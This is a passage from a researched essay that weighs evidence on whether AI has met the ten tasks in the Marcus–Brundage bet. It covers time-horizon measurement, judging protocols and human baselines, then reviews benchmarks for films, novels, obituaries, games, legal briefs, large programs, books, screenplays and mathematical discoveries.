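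An analysis by METR (2026) put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, one of the best models of early 2026, at about 12 hours and its 80% horizon at only a little over one hour. The first figure suggests that the model can do a day and a half of an engineer's work, but the second suggests that you would want to check its work on tasks longer than about an hour. On the same curve, the 95% horizon would be roughly five minutes. METR doesn't report horizons for very high reliability, such as 99%, because measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

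The gap between the 50% and 80% figures seems to have grown. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes METR's earlier figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. From GPT-5 to Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon increased about fivefold and the 80% horizon less than threefold. Some of the growth in the gap may come from the method. As a check, METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. This should have made the model look better, and its 80% horizon did almost double, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Without the surprising failures on easy tasks, the curve could drop more steeply and fit the long tasks differently.

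A 50% success rate can also describe two different systems. One always succeeds at half the tasks and always fails at the rest, while the other succeeds at each task half the time. The first is much more useful, because people can learn which work to give it. GPT-5 was a mixture of the two. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

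None of these figures is precise. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's 50% horizon. The interval is wide because METR had too few tasks that were hard enough for the model, and it had estimated the length of many of the longest ones instead of timing people on them. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyses data from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and finds that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

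Later models have made the problem worse. By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. It has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve.

Reliability on one set of tasks may not carry over to another. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's results with figures that OpenAI and Google published for work inside their companies. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. The extrapolations relied on a separate index of AI capability, so the gap might be smaller with METR's own measurements. METR would still expect its horizons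 to be longer, because its tasks are tidier than most jobs. They are self-contained and have clear instructions, and a program can check most of the answers.

### What judges can settle

No program can check whether a screenplay is Oscar-calibre, so human judges will decide the bet. Marcus and Brundage will choose the panel together and give it "broad discretion". The judges can consult anyone they like, take months to decide, and give an opinion on how general a successful system is.

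Discretion is useful because no one can foresee every way of passing a task on a technicality. For example, a developer might avoid invented facts in an obituary by writing only two sentences. An amendment to the bet now addresses this by requiring the biographies and obituaries to match those of the *New York Times* in length and quality. But discretion also means the bettors can't know in advance where the judges will draw the line. If two reasonable panels would decide differently, the result depends partly on who is on the panel.

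The obituary amendment also gives the judges something to compare AI's work with. The organisers could mix AI obituaries with published ones, remove the bylines, and ask experienced editors to rate every obituary and check its facts. The ratings would show whether the editors thought the AI's work was worse than the newspaper's. Before trusting a similar comparison of novels, the organisers should find out whether the judges can tell prizewinning novels from ordinary published ones without being told which is which. If they can't, their verdict on whether the AI's book is Pulitzer-calibre would mean very little.

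Critics can say whether they admire a book and whether it holds up beside books that won prizes, but even good ones couldn't say whether it would have won, because prizes depend on that year's competition and the jury's tastes. Experts can check whether a scientific discovery is correct and new, but it may take decades to find out whether it has changed the field, so a panel with only a few months will have to predict that.

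Agreement between judges is some evidence that they are applying a common standard, though the raw percentage can mislead. As explained earlier, the 94.4% agreement on the Remote Labor Index was no better than chance when AI passed only 2.5% of projects. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. At a 2.5% pass rate, the judges' kappa would be about zero. Claude Fable 5.2 has since passed 41.3% of the projects. Two judges who each passed that many at random would agree about 52% of the time. If the actual judges still agreed 94.4% of the time, their kappa would be about 0.88, which is very good.

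Judges who agree can all be wrong. If each of three judges is right 80% of the time and they make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 90% of the time. But adding more judges doesn't help if a convincing fake fools all of them.

Expert judgement works best when the judges would use the work themselves. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked AI models to design new tests of AI, and its own staff didn't consider any of them useful. The staff build such tests for a living, so their view is stronger evidence than a stranger's rating, though people may also be hard to please when a machine attempts their job. In another task, the models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people, which is a reason not to let AI replace human judges yet, at least for work of this kind.

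The scoring method can change the result as much as the choice of scorers. METR reports that AI agents did substantially worse when people judged their work as a whole than when it was scored with automatic tests. Code can pass every test and still need hours of tidying before a colleague would accept it.

Sometimes evaluators have to reach a conclusion before they have a suitable test. METR (2026) called Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results. It based this judgement mainly on strong performance in one task, a questionnaire that Anthropic filled in, and an interview with an Anthropic researcher. Anthropic could also review and edit the text before METR approved the final version. METR disclosed all this and said where it was uncertain, so readers can decide how much weight to give the conclusion. But another group couldn't repeat the judgement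 the way it could rerun a benchmark.

### When the human comparison goes wrong

A verdict of "human level" can also be wrong because researchers measured the humans badly. Many baselines include too few people. An AI at the 80th percentile of a profession would beat every one of five randomly chosen experts about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 33%). So even if an AI beats all five experts in a study, a fifth of the profession could easily be better than it.

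Motivation is another problem. Someone paid a flat fee to answer 200 questions has little reason to check her work, while an AI model's effort doesn't depend on pay. The freelancers whose projects make up the Remote Labor Index had done the work for paying clients, so they had a much better reason to do it well.

People and AI may also have different amounts of time or different tools. In METR's original study, a person who hadn't finished after eight hours counted as a failure, but the AI models had no time limit, though METR now sets one. Its human testers usually get the same instructions and tools as the AI, but they are new to each project. METR says its figures probably overestimate how long the work would take a professional who already knew the project, so a two-hour horizon is closer to what a new employee could do in two hours.

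That makes the AI look better, but METR's treatment of failed attempts makes it look worse. METR calculates a task's length only from the people who succeeded, so if one person finishes in two hours and two others give up, it counts as a two-hour task. When ErnestScribbler (2026) took the failures into account in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, AI's time horizons rose by 28% to 47%. People also vary a lot in how long they take, and a systematic error as large as that variation would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

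The rate at which horizons were doubling changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis. This is reassuring for estimates of how quickly AI is improving, but less helpful for judging whether AI has reached human level. That verdict depends on how good AI is now, and an error that affects every model equally can make the estimate of current ability wrong without changing the trend.

Readers often can't check for such problems. Of the 49 baselines *HumanVQA* found in its audit, two had no numerical score. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to say what resources their human participants had and how the human test differed from the AI one. If there was no human baseline, it asks them to explain why and offer another point of comparison. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked reports on three leading models against this standard. It found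 that developers included many of the details inconsistently and that no report included all of them.

### What to settle in advance

Organisers can avoid many later arguments by choosing the rules before they see any results. Marcus and Brundage still have about a year before their deadline, so they could do this for the tasks they have left open. A good protocol would fix:

- **The passing rule.** Organisers should say how many tasks AI must pass, whether it must pass any particular ones, and whether a very low score on one ability can sink the whole result.
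- **Repetition.** For each task, they should set the number of new examples, the number AI must get right, and how many times a developer can try again. One great discovery may be enough, but one good brief isn't.
- **The conditions for AI.** These include the budget, the time limit, the tools, the amount of human help and the harness, which was enough to change GPT-6 Astra's score on the ARC games from 62.7% to 99.9%.
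- **The conditions for people.** Organisers should choose the comparison group, its size and its pay, give it comparable time and tools, and decide how to count people who give up.
- **The judges.** The bettors should name them early, along with the works they will use for comparison. They should also decide whether the judges will know which work came from AI and what happens if they disagree.
- **Untried tasks.** The judges need to know what evidence would persuade them that AI could have done something nobody attempted.

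Organisers should also publish the result for each task as well as the final verdict. Someone who thinks ordinary tasks matter most, or that a single serious weakness should disqualify an AI, could then apply a different rule to the same results.

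## What AI can do on the six ordinary and professional tasks

Marcus and Brundage's list has six tasks that don't require exceptional ability. AI can probably do one, answering questions about a new novel, and it is close on legal briefs. It doesn't yet seem able to learn almost any video game as quickly as people can. Nobody could show that a 10,000-line program has no bugs. The closest tests for the film and obituary tasks leave out too much of what those tasks require to show whether AI can do them.

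Many of these tests used models that were old by late 2026. An old model's success still counts, because newer models are usually better, but its failure is weak evidence about the best current systems. The bet also allows a generous budget for preparing a model for each task. Researchers rarely spend that much on adapting a model to a test, so the scores they report may be lower than a model could achieve under the bet's terms.

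### Films

The film task requires an AI to watch a mainstream film it has never seen, follow the plot twists and know when to laugh. It must then summarise the film without giving away spoilers or making anything up, and explain the characters' conflicts and motives.

*Evaluating Multimodal Narrative Understanding of Popular Hollywood Films* (Bamman, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tests comprehension of 61 complete films. Each was among the 100 biggest earners of its year and is probably out of copyright, so none is later than 1963. Members of the research team watched each film and wrote four-option multiple-choice questions about plot, character, symbolism and whether viewers learn something before the characters do. In one question, the model has to say why a murderer didn't leave the scene of the crime straight away.

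People discuss popular films at length online, so a model may be able to answer questions about them without watching them. The researchers gave three leading models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, only the title and year of each film. The models got about 40% of the questions right, compared with 25% for guessing. The researchers then removed enough questions to bring the models' scores down to roughly chance, which left 628 questions.

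The best performer on those questions was Gemini 3 Flash, one of Google's smaller models. Its score depended on how much of the film it received:

| What Gemini 3 Flash received | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 26.6% |
| 256 still pictures | 39.3% |
| The dialogue as text | 48.1% |
| Written descriptions of short clips with sound | 58.9% |
| The whole film with sound | 61.1% |

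Members of the team who hadn't written the questions got 82.0% right on a sample of ten films. They could go back to any scene as often as they liked, and some of their mistakes came from ambiguous questions. The gap between people and AI is wider than the raw scores suggest, because guessing helps a weak viewer more. If a viewer knows a fraction *k* of the answers and guesses the rest, then

accuracy = *k* + (1 − *k*)/4

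On that assumption, Gemini knew about 48% of the answers and the people about 76%.

The written descriptions worked almost as well as the film, and the difference is within the margin of error. A model that can't process two hours of video could therefore read another model's description of it, which the bet's terms probably allow.

However, the researchers tested the strongest models only on what they remembered about the films, not on whether they could follow them. The test also has no summaries, no recent films and nothing about when to laugh. Laughter wouldn't be hard to add, since researchers could record an audience watching *His Girl Friday*, a 1940 comedy already in the test, and see whether a model picks out the moments when people laugh. Small models clearly fall short of the film task, but this study doesn't show whether the best models of late 2026 can do it.

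### Novels

The novel task is similar, but Marcus and Brundage add that the AI must answer "reliably" and go beyond the literal text in ways that would be clear to ordinary people.

The length of a novel is no longer much of an obstacle. *SagaScale* (2026) tested 12 leading models on full-length novels, which averaged more than 250,000 tokens (words or parts of words) in English and 320,000 in Chinese. An automated system wrote the questions using outside sources such as Wikipedia, but the models could use only the novel to answer them. Most struggled, with the exception of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from 2025. Giving a model the whole book could work much better than having it search for relevant passages. This makes sense if the evidence for a character's motive is spread across several chapters in small hints that don't look relevant on their own.

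*NovelHopQA* (2025) measured how well models combine such hints. Each question requires one to four linked facts. To say who will inherit a house, for example, a reader might need to know who married whom, who has died and what was in the will. Accuracy fell as questions required more facts and as the text got longer.

Interpretation is harder to test. *Literary Evidence Retrieval via Long-Context Language Models* (2025) tested it with passages of literary criticism, each with a quotation from the novel under discussion removed. A model was given the passage and the whole novel, and asked for the missing quotation. It had to work out what the critic was arguing and which words in the novel would support it. Most readers would find this harder than explaining why a character lied. Gemini 2.5 Pro found the right quotation 62.5% of the time, and a human expert managed 55.0% on part of the same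 data.

These tests differ from the bet mainly in that the models could have learned about the books in training. *NovelHopQA* uses only out-of-copyright novels, and the critics were writing about famous ones. *PRELUDE* (2025) avoids part of the problem with newly written prequels. The model must judge whether a character's invented past fits the book. It can't have learned about that past in training, though it may still have learned about the book.

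A novel published this month would be a fairer test, and easy to arrange. In 2025 a model could outdo an expert on old novels, and it would be surprising if its successors couldn't follow a new one in late 2026, so the evidence suggests the task is done. The word "reliably" leaves some doubt, because Marcus and Brundage didn't say how many mistakes a reliable reader can make.

### Biographies and obituaries

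Marcus and Brundage want engaging biographies and obituaries that match those in the *New York Times* in length and quality, with no obviously invented facts.

Researchers usually test a much simpler task. In FActScore, a standard test, a model writes a biography, and a checker splits it into individual claims and compares each with a source. *Beyond Precision* (2026) used this test with 183 biographies and Wikipedia as the source, but tested only older open models such as Llama 3.1.

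The instructions can make the task easier still. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) told the model to leave out details it was uncertain about and to "Keep each sentence focused on a single fact". The paper's example is a life of Albert Einstein in six short sentences. One says he won the Nobel Prize in 1921, although he received the 1921 prize in 1922. Few readers would call this an obvious hallucination, but a good obituary editor would catch it.

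A model that follows these instructions will make few mistakes, but its writing will be dull. More vivid writing risks more mistakes. *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir* (2026) compared AI-written autobiography with the documented record of the person's life and found unsupported scenes in 96.7% of the days. Such scenes are more likely in an autobiography than in an obituary, since even human authors reconstruct conversations they can't fully remember. But an obituary also needs telling details, and a model that can't find any may make one up.

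Accuracy gets harder with length. Suppose an obituary makes 80 factual claims and each has a 99% chance of being right. The chance that all of them are right is

0.99⁸⁰ ≈ 45%

If each claim has a 99.9% chance of being correct, the chance that all of them are correct rises to 92%. A developer could have a second model check every claim against published sources, and the bet's budget would easily cover this. The judges also have to overlook small errors, like those newspapers correct in their own obituaries, because the wording rules out only "obvious" hallucinations.

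Finding the material may be harder. Many people who get an obituary in the *Times* are far less famous than Einstein, and reporters often learn the best stories by phoning the family. *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) comes a little closer to this situation. It compares Gemini 2.5 Pro's biographies of 524 computer scientists with facts that others had collected, but it measures only factual consistency, not whether the biographies are enjoyable to read. The task looks feasible for a system that searches for facts and checks them, but these studies don't test it at the length and quality that the bet requires.

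### Video games

The game task requires an AI to learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, then solve original puzzles in it. GPT-6 Astra's results on the ARC-AGI-3 games show that AI can do this in simple, turn-based worlds. Many commercial games are harder because the player has to make sense of a detailed, moving picture and react in time.

AI has finished some well-known commercial games. Planned Obsolescence (2026), a blog about the future of AI, reports that Claude Opus 4.7 completed *Pokémon Red* in May 2026, after about 112,000 steps over several months. In June, Claude Fable completed *Pokémon FireRed* in about 50 hours, which the blog describes as not far from what a typical ten-year-old would need. Finishing a game takes much longer than learning its basics, so 50 hours doesn't count against Fable. But both games are more than 20 years old, the second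 is a remake of the first, and there are many guides to them online. Both games also wait for the player to choose the next move.

*Slay the Spire 2*, a card game released in 2026, is a better test of learning something new. According to Planned Obsolescence, AI agents won six of ten runs at the lowest difficulty and none of 21 at a higher one. This is well below what a top player could do after 50 hours, but the bet requires only learning the basics, and six wins in ten runs probably meet that standard. However, the agents used a harness designed for this game, and a system that needs a developer to build a new harness for every game isn't one that can learn almost any game.

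AI does less well on tests that cover many games. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (September 2026), a survey, describes results on GameWorld, which has 170 tasks in 34 games. The comparison with humans is very weak because it includes only one novice, who completed 55.3% of the tasks, and one expert, who completed 77.1%. Still, all 18 combinations of model and control method did worse than both, even though the AI had a large time advantage because the game paused while the model generated its next action.

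*AI GameStore* (2026) used versions of popular games from digital stores. The best models of early 2026 scored less than 10% of the human average on most of them, and had particular trouble with games that required memory, planning or learning how the game's world worked. The same models also did very badly on the ARC-AGI-3 games, which newer models mastered within months, so the result may already be out of date.

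More recently, *Learn2Play Bench* (October 2026) compared college students and AI agents on unfamiliar games, which they played repeatedly and whose rules they had to discover. The best student reached a higher maximum score than any agent. The students seemed to explore more. After a poor round, they set a new personal best in the next one 33% of the time, compared with 22% for the agents, which tended to repeat sequences of moves they had already tried. An agent using Claude Opus 5.5 beat the best student at two games, including one that requires combining clues and carrying out a long series of steps to rescue passengers. Agents were generally better at long sequences and exact calculation, while the best students were better at finding new strategies. But the bet is about ordinary adults, a lower standard than the best of a group of college students.

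People don't learn every game quickly either. In *Game2Player* (2026), 15 first-time players attempted a set of downloadable games in real time and completed 51.8% of the tasks. If the judges require an AI to manage nearly every game it tries, it will have to do better than these players did.

AI has learned the basics of several turn-based games, some of them new to it. It hasn't shown that it can do the same with fast games, or with almost any game a judge might choose, so it probably hasn't completed the task as worded.

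### Legal briefs

Marcus and Brundage require "cogent, persuasive" briefs with no invented cases. AI has done well in blind comparisons on smaller pieces of legal writing. *VLAIR* (2025), a study by the AI testing company Vals AI, gave 200 legal research questions to four AI products and to lawyers at a US firm. The lawyers could use any resource except generative AI. Other lawyers and law librarians marked the answers without knowing who had written them.

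The AI products scored between 74% and 78%, and the lawyers scored 69%. AI did better on three-quarters of the questions, by an average of 31 points. Where the lawyers did better, their average lead was 9 points. The lawyers may have lost marks for brevity, because shorter answers could leave out points in the marking guide. Vals AI had a customer relationship with at least one of the companies behind the products, and let any of them withdraw its product before publication.

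Stanford University's *AI outperforms law professors in blind study* (2026) reports a similar result for questions from law students. Sixteen professors wrote and answered 40 questions about contracts, then made 2,918 comparisons of anonymous answers, according to TaxProf Blog's *Salinas et al.: Law Professors Prefer AI over Peer Answers* (2026). They preferred the AI's answer to a colleague's about 75% of the time and flagged the AI's answers as misleading or harmful much less often than their colleagues' answers.

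But a lawyer writing a brief must do more than answer a question, because she has to decide which arguments to make, which to leave out and how to present them to a particular court. *BriefMe* (2025) tests parts of this work, such as completing an argument or finding a supporting case. *Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (2025) found that leading models could pass the multiple-choice part of Indian law exams, but that none matched the top human candidate in long written answers. The models cited authorities imprecisely and didn't follow the structure that the court expected. Those models are now old, and a lawyer doesn't have to be the top candidate to be persuasive.

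Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) reports how late-2026 models did on a test of complete legal assignments built by the legal AI company Harvey. The November results cover 120 private tasks in areas such as mergers, property and litigation. The leading model, Gemini 4 Argon, met 96.3% of the individual marking criteria, but it met every criterion on only 27.1% of the tasks. These figures are consistent, since a model with an independent 96.3% chance of meeting each of 35 criteria would meet all of them about 27% of the time. Without results for lawyers, we can't tell whether a good lawyer would do better.

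The rankings also depend heavily on the test conditions. In July, *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) reported results from Artificial Analysis' own version of the same test, in which Claude Fable 5 came first and met every criterion on 14.2% of tasks. In the Vals AI version in November, the newer Claude Fable 5.2 met every criterion on 5.0% of tasks and came 37th of 44. The newer model is unlikely to be that much worse at law. The two versions used different harnesses and AI graders, which probably explains most of the change.

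AI graders are a particular problem for a task that depends on persuasion. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), models took a written exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal, which hears disputes about public contracts. GPT-4o graded their work much more generously than the human examiners did and missed many of the legal and logical weaknesses they found. Newer graders may be better, but AI approval is still weak evidence that a brief would persuade a judge.

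Courts keep finding cases invented by AI. *AI Hallucination Cases*, by the lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin, lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-invented content. The list had about 712 entries at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 2,184 by October 2026. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, attributed 885 of the American entries to people representing themselves and 587 to lawyers. Entries involving US lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, then to 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

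This record shows that many people file AI-written work without checking it, but it doesn't measure how often the best AI invents cases. Nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings were sound or how many invented cases went unnoticed. Use of AI has also grown quickly. In a sample of 1,600 federal complaints cited in *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a detector flagged about 1% of the text as AI-generated in 2023 and 18% in 2026. Most entries for US lawyers don't identify the tool, which could be an old or free one. The decisions also lag behind the technology. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware judge's November 2026 ruling on a brief from the year before.

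Specialist products carry this risk too. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found invented or incorrect content in 17% to 33% of answers from legal research tools. But a developer trying to win the bet wouldn't have to rely on a model's first draft. A program can look up every citation in a database and reject a brief if any case doesn't exist, which is much easier than writing the brief.

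A good system would have to find real authority for each statement of law that rests on an invented case, or drop the argument, and check that the brief describes each real case accurately. Deleting the invented cases wouldn't be enough. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon case, lawyers removed the fake citations but left in the statements of law those citations had supposedly supported, which the court called a cover-up.

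Success in court is also poor evidence of persuasion. Bloomberg Law's *Do-It-Yourself Lawsuits Aided by AI Are Clogging US Courts* (2026) reports that Amr Abouelmagd used ChatGPT to help write his filings in a child-custody dispute and won an order from Justice Sonia Sotomayor of the US Supreme Court. But the order looked like a routine denial of an emergency motion, so he might have won with a much worse brief.

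An AI system with a citation checker can probably write a cogent brief without inventing cases. Moskovitz thinks experienced appellate lawyers are still more persuasive. If "persuasive" means as good as an ordinary competent lawyer, the evidence suggests that AI can already write a persuasive brief. The natural way to test this would be to have judges compare whole briefs without knowing who wrote them, but none of these studies did so.

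### Ten thousand lines of code

For the last of the six tasks, an AI must "reliably" write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from an ordinary-language description or by talking to a non-expert. Just joining existing libraries together doesn't count.

AI can write programs of that size. Jack Clark's *Import AI 466* (July 2026) describes MirrorCode, a benchmark from Epoch AI and METR that requires an AI to rebuild a program without seeing its code. The AI can run the original and observe how it responds to inputs. On 17 of the 25 programs, at least one attempt passed every test, and on four more the best attempt passed over 99% of them. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 both rebuilt a 16,000-line program for analysing evolutionary trees, at a cost of $100 to $400. Opus 4.7 also rebuilt a configuration language whose original has 61,000 lines. Leading models from a year earlier would have scored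 about 30% on the benchmark.

These results are impressive, but one perfect attempt doesn't show that a system is reliable. Rebuilding a program is also easier to check than writing a new one from someone's description, because the AI can compare its version with the original as it works.

*TestSuiteBench* (October 2026) makes the same point about a C compiler and a web browser that AI agents built with little human help. For both, agents could use existing programs and tests. For new software, an agent has to write its own tests from the description. The researchers asked agents to do this for 165 applications and found that the agents' tests were weak. They concluded that "agents can build software they cannot verify". An agent that misreads the description can easily write a faulty program and then a test that the faulty program passes.

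*ProjDevBench* (2026) is closer in design to the bet. Agents start with only an ordinary-language specification and must choose the structure, write the files and deliver a working system. The benchmark also includes a code review to catch departures from the specification that tests would miss.

Even thorough tests can't show that a program is free of bugs. In *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026), agents rebuild 200 programs, including the database SQLite and the video tool FFmpeg. *SpecFirst* (2026), which uses the same benchmark, counts 248,853 tests. On average, these tests run only 79.7% of a program's lines, so an error in the remaining fifth could go unnoticed. Tests can also miss an error in a line they do run, if it appears only with an input that nobody tried.

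A mathematical proof can cover every input to a program. To verify a program formally, someone states a property in precise logical terms and writes a proof that the code has it. A small program called a proof checker then confirms each step. AI suits this work well because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the AI can try again, as Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction*. Less than a year later, in October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. In some cases Claude had to fix bugs before the proof would work.

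These proofs don't show that the libraries are bug-free. One establishes that certain test programs, built from a library for RISC-V chips, can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. It covers only programs that do one thing at a time, and it doesn't show that their answers are right. A payroll program could have no memory errors and still pay everyone the wrong amount. To rule that out, someone would have to state exactly what the right amount is in every case, including overtime, sick leave and a change of tax year, and could make a mistake in doing so. A non-expert who describes a payroll program in ordinary language will almost certainly leave some of these cases open, and it isn't clear what would count as a bug in those cases. Claude was also working on existing libraries, not writing new programs from a description.

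Human programmers would rarely meet the bet's wording either. The best-known attempt to get close is seL4, the core of an operating system, whose developers proved that it meets its specification. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), this took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of code, and that much code is still too short for the bet. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) reports that the proofs for CompCert, a verified compiler, are eight times as long as its code, a smaller but still daunting ratio.

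Ordinary programmers rely on tests and review, and they expect to fix bugs after release. If a very careful programmer made one mistake per 1,000 lines, scattered at random, her 10,000-line programs would contain ten mistakes on average, and about 1 in 22,000 would contain none. She would need to make fewer than one mistake per 14,000 lines to have an even chance of writing a program of that length without a bug.

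AI has not done the task as literally stated, and a judge could never confirm for most programs that it had. A more reasonable standard is that the program does what the client asked and shows no serious fault in several months of use. The rebuilt programs suggest that AI can sometimes meet that standard when it has an exact model to copy. The weak tests in *TestSuiteBench* give good reason to doubt that it can yet do so reliably from a plain description.

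## What AI can do on the four tasks for exceptional experts

AI's record on the bet's four hardest tasks is very uneven. In autumn 2026 it helped make mathematical discoveries that most forecasters had expected to be years away. It can probably also convert most published proofs into a form that a computer can check, though its results so far fall short of the test the bet requires. There is much less evidence on books and screenplays, and most of it concerns short passages.

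AI must also produce the books, screenplays and discoveries "with little or no human involvement". This condition matters because a mathematician guided the AI through much of the year's most famous discovery.

### Books

Marcus and Brundage ask for Pulitzer-calibre books, "fiction and non-fiction", so one great novel wouldn't be enough.

In 2025 Tuhin Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon compared AI models with writers from graduate creative-writing programmes. Both wrote passages of up to 450 words in the styles of prizewinning authors. Then 28 trained writers and 131 other readers compared the passages without knowing which came from AI. When the models had only instructions and examples, the trained writers strongly preferred the human passages. After the researchers trained ChatGPT on individual authors' complete works, the trained writers preferred the AI's passages, by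 a wide margin for style and a smaller one for quality.

The second result is impressive, and the bet's budget easily covers that kind of training. But the AI beat graduate writers at imitation, which falls far short of beating the authors they were imitating. Critics also tend to praise a prizewinning novel for its distinctive voice.

In 2024, Guillermo Marco, Julio Gonzalo and colleagues compared GPT-4 with Patricio Pron, an established Argentine novelist. Pron and GPT-4 each invented 30 film titles and then wrote a short synopsis for all 60. Literary experts rated Pron's synopses much higher, and they rated GPT-4's higher when it used Pron's titles than when it used its own. GPT-4 is now a very old model, so this result is weak evidence about the best models of late 2026.

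Even a clear win on short passages would not show that AI can match an expert over a whole book. A novel of 100,000 words contains about 222 passages of 450 words. They form more than 24,000 pairs, and any two passages can contradict each other about a character's age or repeat the same image. A turn of phrase that charms a reader at first can become unbearable when it recurs over 300 pages. Some of a novel's most important qualities, such as an ending that changes how we understand the beginning, can't appear in a short passage. Short tests can also be too harsh, because a great novel may have plenty of plain pages.

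Consistency is probably less of an obstacle than it was in 2024. Models can now answer questions about full-length novels, so a developer could have one read a complete draft and list its contradictions. The model might not be able to tell if the draft was dull.

Non-fiction is harder in one respect, because many prizewinning books depend on years of interviews and on papers that nobody has scanned, and an AI can't search a physical archive without human help. But some winners don't need such material. Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, which won the general non-fiction prize in 1980, is mainly a work of ideas, and an AI could attempt a similar book from published sources.

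The Pulitzer Prize for fiction can't be used to judge whether AI can write a Pulitzer-caliber book, because AI systems aren't eligible. The prize is open to American authors and, since 2025, to permanent residents and people who have long made the United States their home. This doesn't make the task impossible, since "Pulitzer-caliber" describes a book's quality, not its eligibility.

These studies suggest that the style of individual pages is no longer the main problem for a specially trained model, but they don't show that AI has written a book of that standard.

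### Screenplays

A screenplay is much shorter than a novel. A page usually takes about a minute on screen, so a feature film needs 100 pages or so, mostly dialogue. An AI has fewer details to keep consistent, but the dialogue has to work when actors speak it, and much of its meaning may lie in what the characters avoid saying.

The synopses in the contest with Pron are a poor guide to whether AI can write an excellent script, because a synopsis contains almost no dialogue. A somewhat closer test is Dramatron, a DeepMind system that turned a one-sentence idea into characters, then a plot, then scenes with dialogue. In 2022, fifteen theatre and film professionals wrote scripts with it, and a theatre company performed some of them. The professionals found it useful, but some complained that its dialogue lacked nuance and subtext. People also chose and edited the material, so even an excellent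 script would not have met the condition of little or no human involvement.

The Oscars are no better a measure than the Pulitzers. In April 2025 the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences said that using generative AI would neither help nor harm a film's chances, but that voters should consider how far a human was "at the heart of the creative authorship". That standard hurts the chances of a screenplay to which a person contributed almost nothing, which is the kind the bet requires. Academy members also usually judge a screenplay after seeing the film, so good acting can make up for a weak scene.

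In a better test, actors would read complete scripts aloud to judges who don't know who wrote them, and some of the scripts would be unfamiliar ones by Oscar-nominated writers. Without a test like this, there is little reason to say AI can do this task, and most of the evidence that it can't is out of date.

### Discoveries

For the discovery task, AI must make "paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries". Its best candidates are in mathematics and theoretical computer science, and most appeared within a period of about three months.

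On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026, *After Math*). The solution shows that the equations that describe flowing liquids can break down. The problem is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million reward. In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solved 372 open problems, by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow's count. Fortnow wrote in *Open No More* (2026) that if the proofs held up, his field had advanced more in 24 hours than in the previous three decades.

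He added that the AI had solved under 10% of the problems it was given, so OpenAI must have tried more than 3,700. A list of the successes alone makes AI look more dependable than it is. This objection doesn't apply to the most famous result, because people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as the problem to watch. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, pointed this out in a post quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

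The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had made with Claude. Three days later, Anthropic and then OpenAI published AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, according to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Researchers had sought this result since the late 1970s. It shows that computing a particular quantity from a table of numbers takes too many additions and multiplications to be efficient as the table grows.

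The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which OpenAI announced on 26 October, is easier to explain and shows more clearly what the AI did.

The problem that computer scientists call 3-SAT is like planning a party with *n* possible guests. You have a list of conditions, each of which mentions three guests, such as "Ann comes, or Bob comes, or Carol stays away", and you have to decide whether any guest list meets every condition. The obvious method is to try every guest list, but there are 2ⁿ of them. With 30 guests that is about a billion, and each extra guest doubles the number.

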